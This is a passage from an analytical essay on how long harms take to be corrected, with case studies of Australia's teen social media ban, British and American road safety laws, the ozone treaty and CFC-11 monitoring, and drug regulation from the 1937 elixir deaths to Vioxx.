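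Australia's delay made it harder to remove children from social media, because most of them were already using it. But the early results reflect weak implementation at least as much as entrenched habits. The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step, says government* reports that in November 2026 the government's lawyer told Australia's High Court he did not know whether the age-checking technology or the platforms' failure to use it was to blame.

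The law took effect across Australia at once, which also makes its effects harder to measure. South Australia had planned its own ban before the national government took up the idea. If that state had gone first, researchers could have compared its children with those in other states, much as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges. Instead, the survey can only compare the same children before the law and after it, when they were also a few months older.

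The government has meanwhile increased the pressure on the platforms. Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* a June bill that would double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. The higher fine has since become law. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* that in October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Pew Research Center (2026) found in *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?* that 82% of Australian adults supported the restrictions.

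The High Court may strike down the law, which Reddit and a campaign group called the Digital Freedom Project have challenged as a restriction on political communication. The court heard the case on 3 and 4 November but did not give a ruling. Later that month the government reached a deal with the Greens on a wider law that would require online services to protect users from harm. TRT Haber's *Avustralya'da kullanıcıların sosyal medya platformlarına doğrudan dava açabilmesi gündemde* reports that this law would allow fines of up to 5% of a company's revenue and let users sue platforms directly. It would also let Australians over 16 switch off the recommendations in their main feed, so it would regulate the design of platforms as well as the age of their users.

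## Road deaths

Nobody disputes that cars kill people, whereas people still dispute the effects of social media. Most road deaths follow soon after the crash, and the cause is usually obvious. Road traffic also best supports the view that time brings correction, because British road deaths fell by almost four-fifths in ninety years while traffic grew enormously. Bernardi and colleagues therefore had good reason to choose British pedestrian collisions as an example of adaptation.

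In 1934, 7,343 people died on Britain's roads, according to RoadPeace's *A history of opposition to road safety measures*. Highways Magazine reports an official total of 1,538 for 2025, the lowest on record outside the pandemic years. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain* gives 342.6 billion vehicle miles for 2025, which works out at 4.5 deaths per billion miles. Our World in Data's *How Britain built some of the world's safest roads* (2025) gives a rate of 111 for 1950, so the rate has fallen by 96% since then. The blog Crooked Timber puts the fall since the 1930s at around 99% but gives no source. That figure is plausible, because it would be right if the roughly 2.3 million vehicles of 1934 averaged about 7,000 miles a year.

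### The years without a speed limit

From 1903 British cars had a speed limit of 20 mph, which hardly anyone obeyed. Parliament abolished it from 1 January 1931. Marsden writes in *The 30mph speed limit sign* that this led to a huge spike in deaths. The official figures in Hansard's *Road Accidents* show a more complicated pattern.

| Year | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 4,886 | 133,888 |
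| 1928 | 6,138 | 164,838 |
| 1930 | 7,305 | 177,895 |
| 1931 | 6,691 | 202,119 |
| 1932 | 6,667 | 206,450 |
| 1933 | 7,125 | 216,401 |

Deaths rose by half in the four years before Parliament abolished the speed limit, fell for two years afterwards, and were back at the 1930 level by 1934. Moran's *Crossing the Road in Britain, 1931-1976* points out that pedestrian deaths were slightly lower in 1934 than in 1930. Injuries jumped by 14% in 1931, perhaps partly because the law that abolished the limit also made insurance compulsory, which gave injured people more reason to report an accident. Abolishing the limit may have done some harm, but most of the rise in deaths came earlier, as cars spread under a limit that nobody enforced.

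In April 1934 the transport minister, Oliver Stanley, proposed a 30 mph limit in towns. Hansard's *Road Traffic Bill* records him predicting that many of the problems would one day "solve themselves automatically", as people developed quicker reactions and inherited caution. But he thought that day was "a long time ahead" and wanted a law in the meantime.

### What the 30 mph limit needed

Parliament could debate road deaths because officials counted them. Until 1926, according to Hansard (1932), they had counted only fatal accidents, not the number of people killed. By the spring of 1934 the government was publishing weekly totals. Isaac Foot, a Liberal MP, told the Commons that 50,837 people had died in eight years. He suspected that the public cared so little because most of the victims were unknown, and that it would care more after a week in which the dead included ministers, archbishops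 and footballers.

Pedestrians also had an organization, the Pedestrians' Association, which the journalist Tom Foley and the peer Viscount Cecil launched in 1929, as Foley's granddaughter Tyrrell (2019) recounts. The motoring organizations opposed it, as did the National "Safety First" Association, which relied heavily on money from the motor trade. According to Moran, the National "Safety First" Association campaigned against both the speed limit and a driving test, and wanted to educate the public instead, especially children.

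Experts had to change their minds too. In 1929 a royal commission advised against speed limits in towns, partly because it thought built-up areas were too hard to define. By late 1933 its chairman, Sir Arthur Griffith-Boscawen, had concluded that towns needed a limit because everything else had failed.

Stanley thought drivers had ignored the old limit because it was unreasonable, so he designed one that they could understand and the police could enforce. It applied wherever there were street lights. Local authorities could extend it to unlit villages, but Stanley refused to make them do so because they would have to enforce it. The Commons committee treated the measure as an experiment, and the headline in Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Activities* (1934) described a limit "until 1939". Collingridge later recommended measures that, like a rule that expires, are easy to reverse.

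The limit took effect on 18 March 1935, eleven months after Stanley's speech. Less than four weeks later, weekly deaths had fallen to 85, the lowest since the weekly figures began, according to the Dominion's *Large Decrease in Deaths on Road* (1935). Police patrolled in unmarked cars, and according to Crooked Timber, there were more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first calendar year. There were 822 fewer deaths in 1935 than in 1934, a fall of 11% (United Press Association, 1936).

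Stanley's successor, Leslie Hore-Belisha, suggested that the figures conclusively proved the wisdom of controlling speed. They weren't conclusive, because a compulsory driving test and marked pedestrian crossings were introduced at about the same time, and an earlier fall, in 1931, had not lasted. This fall lasted longer, and Commercial Motor reports 6,648 deaths in 1938, slightly fewer than in 1929 although there were 40% more vehicles.

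These gains then disappeared quickly during the war. Drivers had no street lights during the blackout, and the government suspended the driving test. Hansard (1940) records 5,165 road deaths from September 1939 to February 1940, one and a half times as many as in the same months a year earlier.

### Known remedies that waited

Between 1950 and 1966, the distance driven in Britain more than doubled and road deaths rose by just over 50%. Deaths per mile fell, but the yearly total reached about 8,000, more than in 1934. The total did not fall to half the 1934 level until the mid-1990s, about sixty years after the 30 mph limit took effect.

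Some of that time was unavoidable. Britain opened its first motorway in 1958 and then had to build the rest of the network, where driving a mile is now about four times safer than on urban roads. Older cars also had to wear out before stronger ones replaced them. But other remedies came decades after people understood the problem.

In 1934 Foot warned the Commons that a fairly small amount of alcohol could double a driver's reaction time. He also described a recent trial in Liverpool at which the judge objected to a police surgeon examining a driver without his consent. The law banned driving under the influence of drink but set no measurable limit, so the police often struggled to prove the offense. Parliament did not set a blood alcohol limit until 1967, when the police also began to use breathalyzers. Our World in Data reports that yearly deaths in drink-driving collisions later fell by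 82%, to about 300, and credits both enforcement and advertising campaigns that made drunk driving shameful. Social attitudes probably needed years to change. Parliament could have set the limit sooner, although the police also needed a practical roadside test.

The delay in requiring people to wear seat belts was shorter but less excusable. New British cars had belts in the front seats from the late 1960s, but most people didn't wear them. Parliament rejected several attempts to make wearing them compulsory, largely because opponents thought it should be a personal choice. When a law took effect in 1983, the share of drivers wearing belts rose almost immediately from about 40% to more than 90%. The Australian state of Victoria had introduced a similar law in 1970.

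Progress has since slowed. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* describes a flatter trend in deaths since 2010, and the number of people killed or seriously injured rose in 2025. In January 2026 the government set a target to cut that number by 65% by 2035, according to UKROEd's *DfT data highlights role for driver education under new strategy*. The slowdown suggests that the passing of time is not enough to make roads safer.

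### American car safety rules

In the United States, deaths per mile driven fell by more than three-quarters between 1921 and 1966, before the federal government regulated the design of cars. This decline is some of the best evidence for gradual adaptation, though states and cities produced much of it by licensing drivers, installing traffic lights and building better roads. In the early 1960s the rate stopped falling, and by 1966 about 51,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year.

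The lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. The car industry and most safety campaigns blamed crashes on bad drivers. Nader argued that manufacturers were also responsible, because many injuries came from a "second collision", in which the driver's body hit a rigid steering column or a hard dashboard. Researchers at Cornell University had been documenting these injuries since the early 1950s, more than ten years before Nader's book.

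General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president apologized to him at a Senate hearing in March 1966. The scandal made the book famous. In September, President Lyndon Johnson signed one law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars and another that pressed states to improve road safety. The agency that enforces the standards is now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The first standards applied to cars built from 1968 and required features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash.

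The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that the standards had not reduced deaths overall, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and endangered pedestrians. Later studies mostly found that riskier driving offset only part of the benefit. Those studies could use better data, because NHTSA has kept a national database of fatal crashes since 1975. It records details of the vehicles, people and road involved in every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days.

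With that database, researchers can compare cars with a safety feature to similar cars without it. In 2015 NHTSA estimated that safety technologies had saved about 613,500 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The agency was partly judging its own work. The total also includes features that manufacturers introduced before any standard required them, but even half that number would be a large success.

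The seat belts also depended on laws requiring people to wear them. Federal law had required belts in new cars since 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore one. In 1984 New York became the first state to require drivers to wear them. Most other states followed, and about nine in ten Americans now wear seat belts.

### The rise in American pedestrian deaths

American pedestrian deaths fell for about thirty years, to 4,109 in 2009. They then rose to more than 7,500 in 2022, an increase of over 80%, and were still about 7,000 in 2024. Britain, where about 400 pedestrians die each year, has less than a third of the American rate per person.

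Researchers do not agree on a single cause. Americans bought more SUVs and pickup trucks, whose high fronts strike a person's chest or head instead of the legs. A 2023 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found that vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit than cars with low, sloping hoods. But most of the increase in deaths happened after dark, which vehicle size alone can't explain. Phones, poor lighting and fast, wide suburban roads probably contributed too.

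The national database recorded these deaths throughout, so the rise was visible. But the American standards mainly protect people inside the car. The European Union adopted tests in 2003 that require car fronts to do less damage to pedestrians. NHTSA proposed a comparable standard only in September 2024, fifteen years after the rise began. A corrected harm can therefore return when a product changes and its rules stay the same, even if the country keeps excellent records.

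### What time contributed

Time contributed inventions, replacement of old cars and roads, and changes in habits. It may also have contributed some general learning, which the British statistician Reuben Smeed tried to capture in 1949. Using figures from twenty countries for 1938, he found that yearly road deaths *D* roughly followed the number of vehicles *N* and the population *P*:

*D* = 0.0003 × (*NP*²)^(1/3)

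In Smeed's formula, a country with eight times as many vehicles and the same population has twice as many deaths, but the risk per vehicle is three-quarters lower. People seem to adapt to cars as they become common, although countries with more cars also tend to be richer and have better roads and hospitals. The formula gives about 10,000 deaths for Britain in 1966, fairly close to the actual 8,000. It gives about 17,000 for today's 41 million vehicles and 67 million people, which is eleven times the real number.

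If the formula describes fairly well what happens without much deliberate effort, time and experience alone would have slowed the growth in British road deaths but not reversed it. The reversal after 1966 required laws, policing and engineering, which often took effect within a year or two of a decision. Some of these measures needed time, but much of the delay came from waiting for decisions.

Slower growth in car ownership would have reduced exposure to traffic, but perhaps by less than one might expect. By Smeed's formula, Britain would have needed about 30% fewer vehicles to match the 11% fall in deaths in 1935. The formula is based on comparisons between countries, so it can't show exactly what would have happened in one of them. But it suggests that a police-enforced speed limit, along with driving tests and pedestrian crossings, reduced deaths in a year by as much as taking about 700,000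 vehicles off the road would have.

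## Ozone-depleting chemicals

Ozone depletion, unlike road crashes, can't be seen or felt. Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded gasoline, led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. They replaced poisonous gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. CFCs don't burn, aren't toxic in ordinary use and hardly react with anything. Governments nevertheless agreed to cut them just thirteen years after the first clear warning.

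Ozone in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km up, absorbs most of the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where stronger ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The damage is worst over Antarctica. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties, explains that a ring of strong winds traps very cold air there, and clouds that form in the cold speed up the destruction.

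### From a hypothesis to a partial ban

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock used a very sensitive detector he had invented to look for CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, in the air over the Atlantic. He found traces of it all the way to Antarctica and thought it harmless. At the University of California, Irvine, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked what would eventually happen to it. In June 1974 they argued in *Nature* that it would destroy ozone. They inferred this from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any loss. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the signal for action to 1974, though it adds that some may argue people missed important clues earlier.

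The hypothesis gained acceptance fairly quickly in the United States. A National Academy of Sciences committee supported it in 1976. Many consumers had already stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the federal government banned them in nearly all spray cans. Sprays accounted for about half of American CFC consumption, and they were the easiest use to give up because butane, pumps and roll-ons were cheap alternatives. Congress had also amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to let the EPA restrict substances that it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere, without first proving damage.

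### Why progress stalled

In October 1980 the EPA announced that it was considering a cap on CFCs for the remaining uses, such as refrigeration, air conditioning and foam. The Reagan administration took office three months later and let the plan lapse. Manufacturers and users of CFCs had formed a lobby to oppose further rules. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, stopped most of its research on substitutes, since few customers would pay more for a new chemical while the old one remained legal. European governments accepted only mild limits. World production had fallen as fewer spray cans used CFCs, but it was growing again by 1983.

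The problem also came to seem smaller than scientists had feared. In 1979, the National Academy estimated that the world would eventually lose about 16% of its ozone if CFC releases continued unchanged. It lowered that estimate to 5% to 9% in 1982 and to 2% to 4% in 1984. A government that waited for better knowledge during those years would have become less worried with each new estimate. But the models behind the estimates left out the reactions on polar clouds, so they did not predict the ozone loss that was happening over Antarctica.

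### The Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica since the late 1950s. In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that October ozone there had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to below 200. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. The scientists at Halley Bay could recognize the change because they had more than 25 years of their own readings for comparison.

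Two months earlier, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation on the ozone layer but did not require any cuts. On 16 September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by 1998. The negotiators did not rely on the Antarctic hole, because scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused it. Research flights from Chile into the hole that month showed that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide, a product of the destructive reaction, was high, but the results came out after the treaty was signed.

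The EPA estimated in 1988 that halving consumption would not stop chlorine from building up, and that a cut of about 85% was needed. The treaty's members therefore agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

The thirteen years from 1974 to 1987 cover only the steps up to the decision. Emissions of the main CFCs took until the early 1990s to fall by about half, so the full correction took closer to twenty years, still much less than for leaded gasoline. Even the delay before the decision did harm, because the amount of CFCs in the air roughly doubled between 1974 and 1987.

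### What ended the stall

People often credit this success to six conditions. Comparing the stalled years with 1990 helps to show how much each one explains.

| Condition | From 1980 to early 1985 | By 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the harm | Instruments were running, but no clear loss had been reported | Scientists had measured the Antarctic loss and traced it to chlorine |
| Few producers | About twenty companies made most CFCs | Little change |
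| Substitutes | Ready for sprays, but costly or untested for many other uses | Companies were testing them and building plants |
| DuPont's position | Opposed further rules | Supported a phase-out |
| Trade penalties for non-members | None | In the treaty |
| Limits that members could tighten | None | Already used in London |

The number of producers hardly changed, so it can't explain why the stall ended. Having few producers may still have helped, because governments had fewer companies to negotiate with and monitor. Substitutes are a weaker explanation than they seem, because chemists already knew of several candidates in the 1970s. Companies had little reason to pay to test them until they expected CFCs to become illegal or scarce. In 1986 DuPont said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. No substitute was ready partly because governments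 had failed to decide.

DuPont changed its position in two stages. In September 1986 it began to support international limits on CFCs. The ozone hole had made the danger harder to dismiss, but a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council had also forced the EPA to revisit the issue, and American companies feared a national law that would not bind their foreign competitors. Then in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also declining over the populated northern latitudes. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, although its chairman had told senators earlier that month that the evidence did not justify doing so. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes. A company that sold only CFCs might have fought longer in the face of the same evidence.

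The treaty's rules help explain why the cuts came so quickly once the stall ended, though they can't have ended it, because they did not exist yet. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and the treaty also restricted trade in products containing them, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. Money also mattered, since China and India joined only after the London meeting had created the Multilateral Fund. The fund helps developing countries meet their obligations, as the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* describes. It is hard to say how many countries the trade rules would have brought in without the fund.

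The rule for tightening the treaty has clearer effects. Normally each country must ratify a change to a treaty, which can take years. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote if they cannot all agree. The new schedule binds every member. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification. The voting rule let governments start with a treaty that was too weak and strengthen it as the evidence improved.

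Direct measurement of ozone loss best explains why the stall ended. The instruments had been running all along, but the loss had to become large enough to stand out from natural variation, and someone had to believe the readings.

Slower growth in CFC use would have limited the damage, since ozone loss depends on how much chlorine has accumulated. It would also have delayed the ozone hole, which was the most persuasive evidence. But scientists needed to find only traces of CFC-11 in the air to give their 1974 warning, so they could have given it even if CFC use had been much lower.

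### The illegal CFC-11 of the 2010s

The clearest evidence that permanent monitoring shortens the delay in correcting a harm came long after the ban. By 2010, countries were reporting almost no CFC-11 production. The gas was still leaking from old foam and refrigerators, but those leaks should have slowly declined.

Scientists can check such reports without visiting a factory. They measure CFC-11 at remote stations, calculate how much the atmosphere contains, and compare the yearly change with the amount that sunlight destroys. If sunlight destroys 100,000 metric tons in a year but the total in the air falls by only 50,000, emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. If the total later falls by only 37,000 tons a year while sunlight destroys as much as before, emissions have risen to 63,000 tons a year.

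In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, and concluded that somebody was probably making it again. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked well. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tons of the yearly increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

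China inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders, although it reported finding far smaller quantities than had been emitted. Annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tons, to roughly 52,000 tons in 2019, close to the average before the increase. The timing strongly suggests that exposure and enforcement stopped the illegal production, though the atmospheric data can't show why each factory stopped.

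Detection took about five years, mostly because scientists had to distinguish new emissions from old leaks and changes in air circulation. The remaining steps took less than two years. Governments had already accepted that CFC-11 was harmful and banned it, so they moved straight from the discovery to implementing the ban. Without the measurements, the official figures would have continued to show almost no production.

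The network also had gaps. Rigby's team could locate only about half of the increase because many industrial regions have no station near enough to detect their emissions. The treaty's members discussed new stations, especially in the Global South, at a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, but according to the Ozone Secretariat they could not agree on operating arrangements for the host countries and adopted no decision.

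Measurement doesn't always lead to a quick correction either. HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, does little harm to ozone but is a very potent greenhouse gas, and the treaty now controls it. In 2020 scientists reported record emissions of HFC-23, far above what national reports implied. According to the policy institute IISD, discrepancies between monitoring and reporting were among the more contentious subjects at the members' November 2025 meeting. A year later the gap remained, and the members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. Scientists had traced much of the extra CFC-11 to two provinces, but governments were still trying to explain the gap in HFC-23.

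### Damage that outlasts the correction

The members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer recovers much more slowly because CFCs stay in the air so long. CFC-11 has an average atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years, and CFC-12, the other main CFC, has one of about 100 years. The share of a gas that remains after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is its average lifetime in years. About 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 released in 1987 will still be in the atmosphere in 2037.

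WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the UN's 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept their policies. By 2025, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica had fallen only about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimates that the hole will recover later, in the 2070s. The full report of the next UN assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

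The hole's size in any one year is weak evidence about this trend. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst, about 27% less than the average for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the seventh largest since 1979, mainly because the ring of winds around Antarctica was unusually strong. Atmospheric scientist Paul Newman, quoted in The Pulse of NH, said it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

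Some ozone-depleting substances still escape into the air because the treaty lets companies use them as feedstocks, meaning ingredients for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris together could delay recovery by up to a decade.

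The treaty still prevented far greater damage. In a 2009 simulation by Newman and his colleagues, production of these chemicals grew by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065. But quick action could not remove the chlorine already in the air. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the next 50 years, because children at the time would grow up under a thinner ozone layer.

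## Medicines and aircraft

Scientists detected the illegal CFC-11 because they kept measuring the air after the ban. Medicines and passenger aircraft get this kind of monitoring permanently. In rich countries a company usually needs approval before it can sell either one, although American companies can sell dietary supplements without it. Once a medicine or aircraft is in use, someone collects reports of harm, and a regulator can stop its use. Harms from medicines and aircraft should therefore be among the quickest to correct.

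### The elixir and the 1938 law

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* notes that no rule required a toxicity test before sale. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

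The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the medicine, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. They could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", a word reserved for products containing alcohol, and it contained none. If the label had said "solution", selling it would have been legal.

By then, a bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that politicians had settled most of their disagreements by 1937 but that Congress had stalled. President Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The public outcry had also added the bill's most important rule, which five years of debate had apparently not produced. Companies now had to show that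 a new drug was safe before they sold it.

### Why Frances Kelsey's delay worked

The German company Grünenthal launched the sedative thalidomide in October 1957. If a woman takes it early in pregnancy, it can stop her baby's arms and legs from forming. More than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities. The first was probably the daughter of a Grünenthal employee who had taken samples home to his pregnant wife. She was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*

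The damage was conspicuous and appeared within months of exposure, but nobody publicly connected it with the drug for almost five more years. West Germany had no national system for reporting birth defects, and most doctors saw at most a few cases. In November 1961 the Hamburg pediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal what he suspected. The company withdrew the drug in Germany less than two weeks later, after a newspaper reported his warning.

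Americans largely escaped thalidomide's harms. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the drug in the United States, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired pharmacologist. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that she was one of seven full-time and four part-time reviewers. If they did not act on an application within 60 days, the drug went on sale automatically. Kelsey did not yet think thalidomide was dangerous, but she rejected the application and asked for better evidence because, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the company had submitted largely doctors' testimonials. When Merrell sent more studies, she found those inadequate too.

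Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in people who had taken thalidomide. Merrell had never mentioned the damage and later claimed not to have known about it, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Kelsey demanded more information. She also wondered what a drug that damaged adults' nerves might do to a fetus, and asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

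Merrell complained to her superiors and pressed her to hurry, but it could not market the drug while she waited. The FDA had limited powers at the time, as Global Health NOW points out, but it could refuse approval on safety grounds. The delay therefore cost the company money and gave it a reason to answer her questions. The tobacco companies had the opposite incentive in 1954, when they promised research and kept selling cigarettes.

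Kelsey's delay worked because she had the legal power to withhold approval and a specific question for the company to answer. Merrell never answered it, but doctors in Germany and Australia did when they connected the drug with malformed babies. Americans could learn from waiting because the drug was already in use in other countries. If every country had waited, the answer would have had to come from tests on pregnant animals, which drug companies did not routinely carry out.

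The law also had a large gap, because a company could give doctors an unapproved drug for experimental use. Merrell supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients. At least 17 children harmed by the drug were born in the United States.

Congress was already considering a drug bill that had grown out of an inquiry into high prices. In July 1962 newspapers reported Kelsey's story, and public support for stricter regulation grew. President Kennedy signed the bill on 10 October and handed Kelsey a pen (*Keeping watch*, University of Chicago Magazine). The law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. That requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The parts of the law more relevant to the disaster ended automatic approval, required patients' consent to most experiments, and made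 companies report adverse reactions to approved drugs.

Regulators with the power to delay medicines also delay good ones. Peltzman, the economist who later criticized the American car standards, argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and left patients worse off overall. Researchers still disagree about how much harm this did.

### RotaShield and the fifteen reports

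On 31 August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in young children. By the following July a national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another. Vaccine manufacturers must forward every adverse event they hear about to this system, and doctors and parents can also submit reports.

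The evidence was much weaker than it may sound. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* calculated how many cases to expect by chance in the week after a dose. Each year, about 51 of every 100,000 infants were hospitalized with intussusception. Infants had received roughly 1.5 million doses, and one week for each dose adds up to about 29,000 years of infant life. About 15 cases should therefore have occurred within a week of a dose even if the vaccine was harmless, and the system had received 12 reports of such cases.

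Officials knew, however, that doctors reported only some cases. In trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 others. Chance could explain the difference, but the package insert listed the condition as a possible side effect. Officials therefore checked medical records in northern California and Minnesota. In both places, the rate in the week after vaccination was about six times the usual rate, but these estimates were based on only one case in California and three in Minnesota.

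The CDC said that the data did not establish cause, but in mid-July it recommended postponing the vaccine until November. The rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so the pause would do little harm. Officials expected more data within several months, and the pause, like Kelsey's, gave them time to answer a specific question.

Two large investigations found that the risk of intussusception was 20 to 30 times higher than normal in the two weeks after the first dose of RotaShield, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. The vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. In October 1999, less than 14 months after it was licensed, an advisory committee stopped recommending it and the manufacturer withdrew it.

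A longer review before licensing would probably have missed the problem unless the trials had also been much larger. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield in trials, so researchers could have expected roughly one extra case among them. They could detect the harm only once the vaccine was widely used, as in Gans's model of learning by doing, and the reporting system helped them detect it quickly.

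The quick withdrawal also had a drawback. Rotavirus killed about 20 American children a year, but the CDC estimated 600,000 deaths a year worldwide, or roughly 46 for every 10,000 births. In many poor countries the vaccine would probably have saved far more children than it harmed. American parents had no other rotavirus vaccine until 2006.

### The record of 462 withdrawn medicines

RotaShield is a famous success, so it may give too favorable a picture of the system. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) tried to find every medicine that regulators or companies had withdrawn because of suspected adverse reactions, excluding herbal and non-prescription products. They searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, reference books and medical databases. For each of the 462 medicines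 they found, nearly all withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, they looked up the dates of its launch, the first published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country.

| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

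The interval in the second row is close to the correction lag. It was a year or less for a quarter of the medicines and 15 years or more for another quarter.

Doctors reported reactions sooner for newer medicines. But among medicines launched after 1960, the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten. Early reports did not lead to faster action either. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that regulators struggled to establish what caused the reactions and enforced their decisions inconsistently.

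The drop from six years to three is partly due to how the researchers collected the data. The study included only medicines withdrawn by 2013, so a medicine launched in 2000 could have a lag of at most 13 years, while one from the 1950s could have a lag of 50. There is also some evidence of real progress, since more than 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole record.

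The study also omits harmful medicines that no country has withdrawn, and it measures delay only until the first withdrawal anywhere. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country each. Some of those countries may have been too cautious, and other countries may never have approved the medicine. But delays were usually longer in African countries than in Europe or North America, and the World Health Organization judged that 39% of African countries lacked adequate regulatory capacity.

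For 71% of the medicines, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, which are doctors' descriptions of individual patients. Regulators and companies often acted on such evidence, though they sometimes took many years. A demand for conclusive proof therefore does not explain most of these delays.

### Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, shows how slow the system can be even when the evidence comes from a large trial. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. By March 2000 Merck had results from a trial comparing it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 arthritis patients. Twenty patients taking Vioxx and four taking naproxen had heart attacks.

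Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, not that Vioxx had damaged it. This was plausible, because naproxen acts somewhat like aspirin and the trial had no placebo group. As in Kehoe's studies of lead, the missing comparison allowed a reassuring explanation. Millions of people took Vioxx while the question was unresolved.

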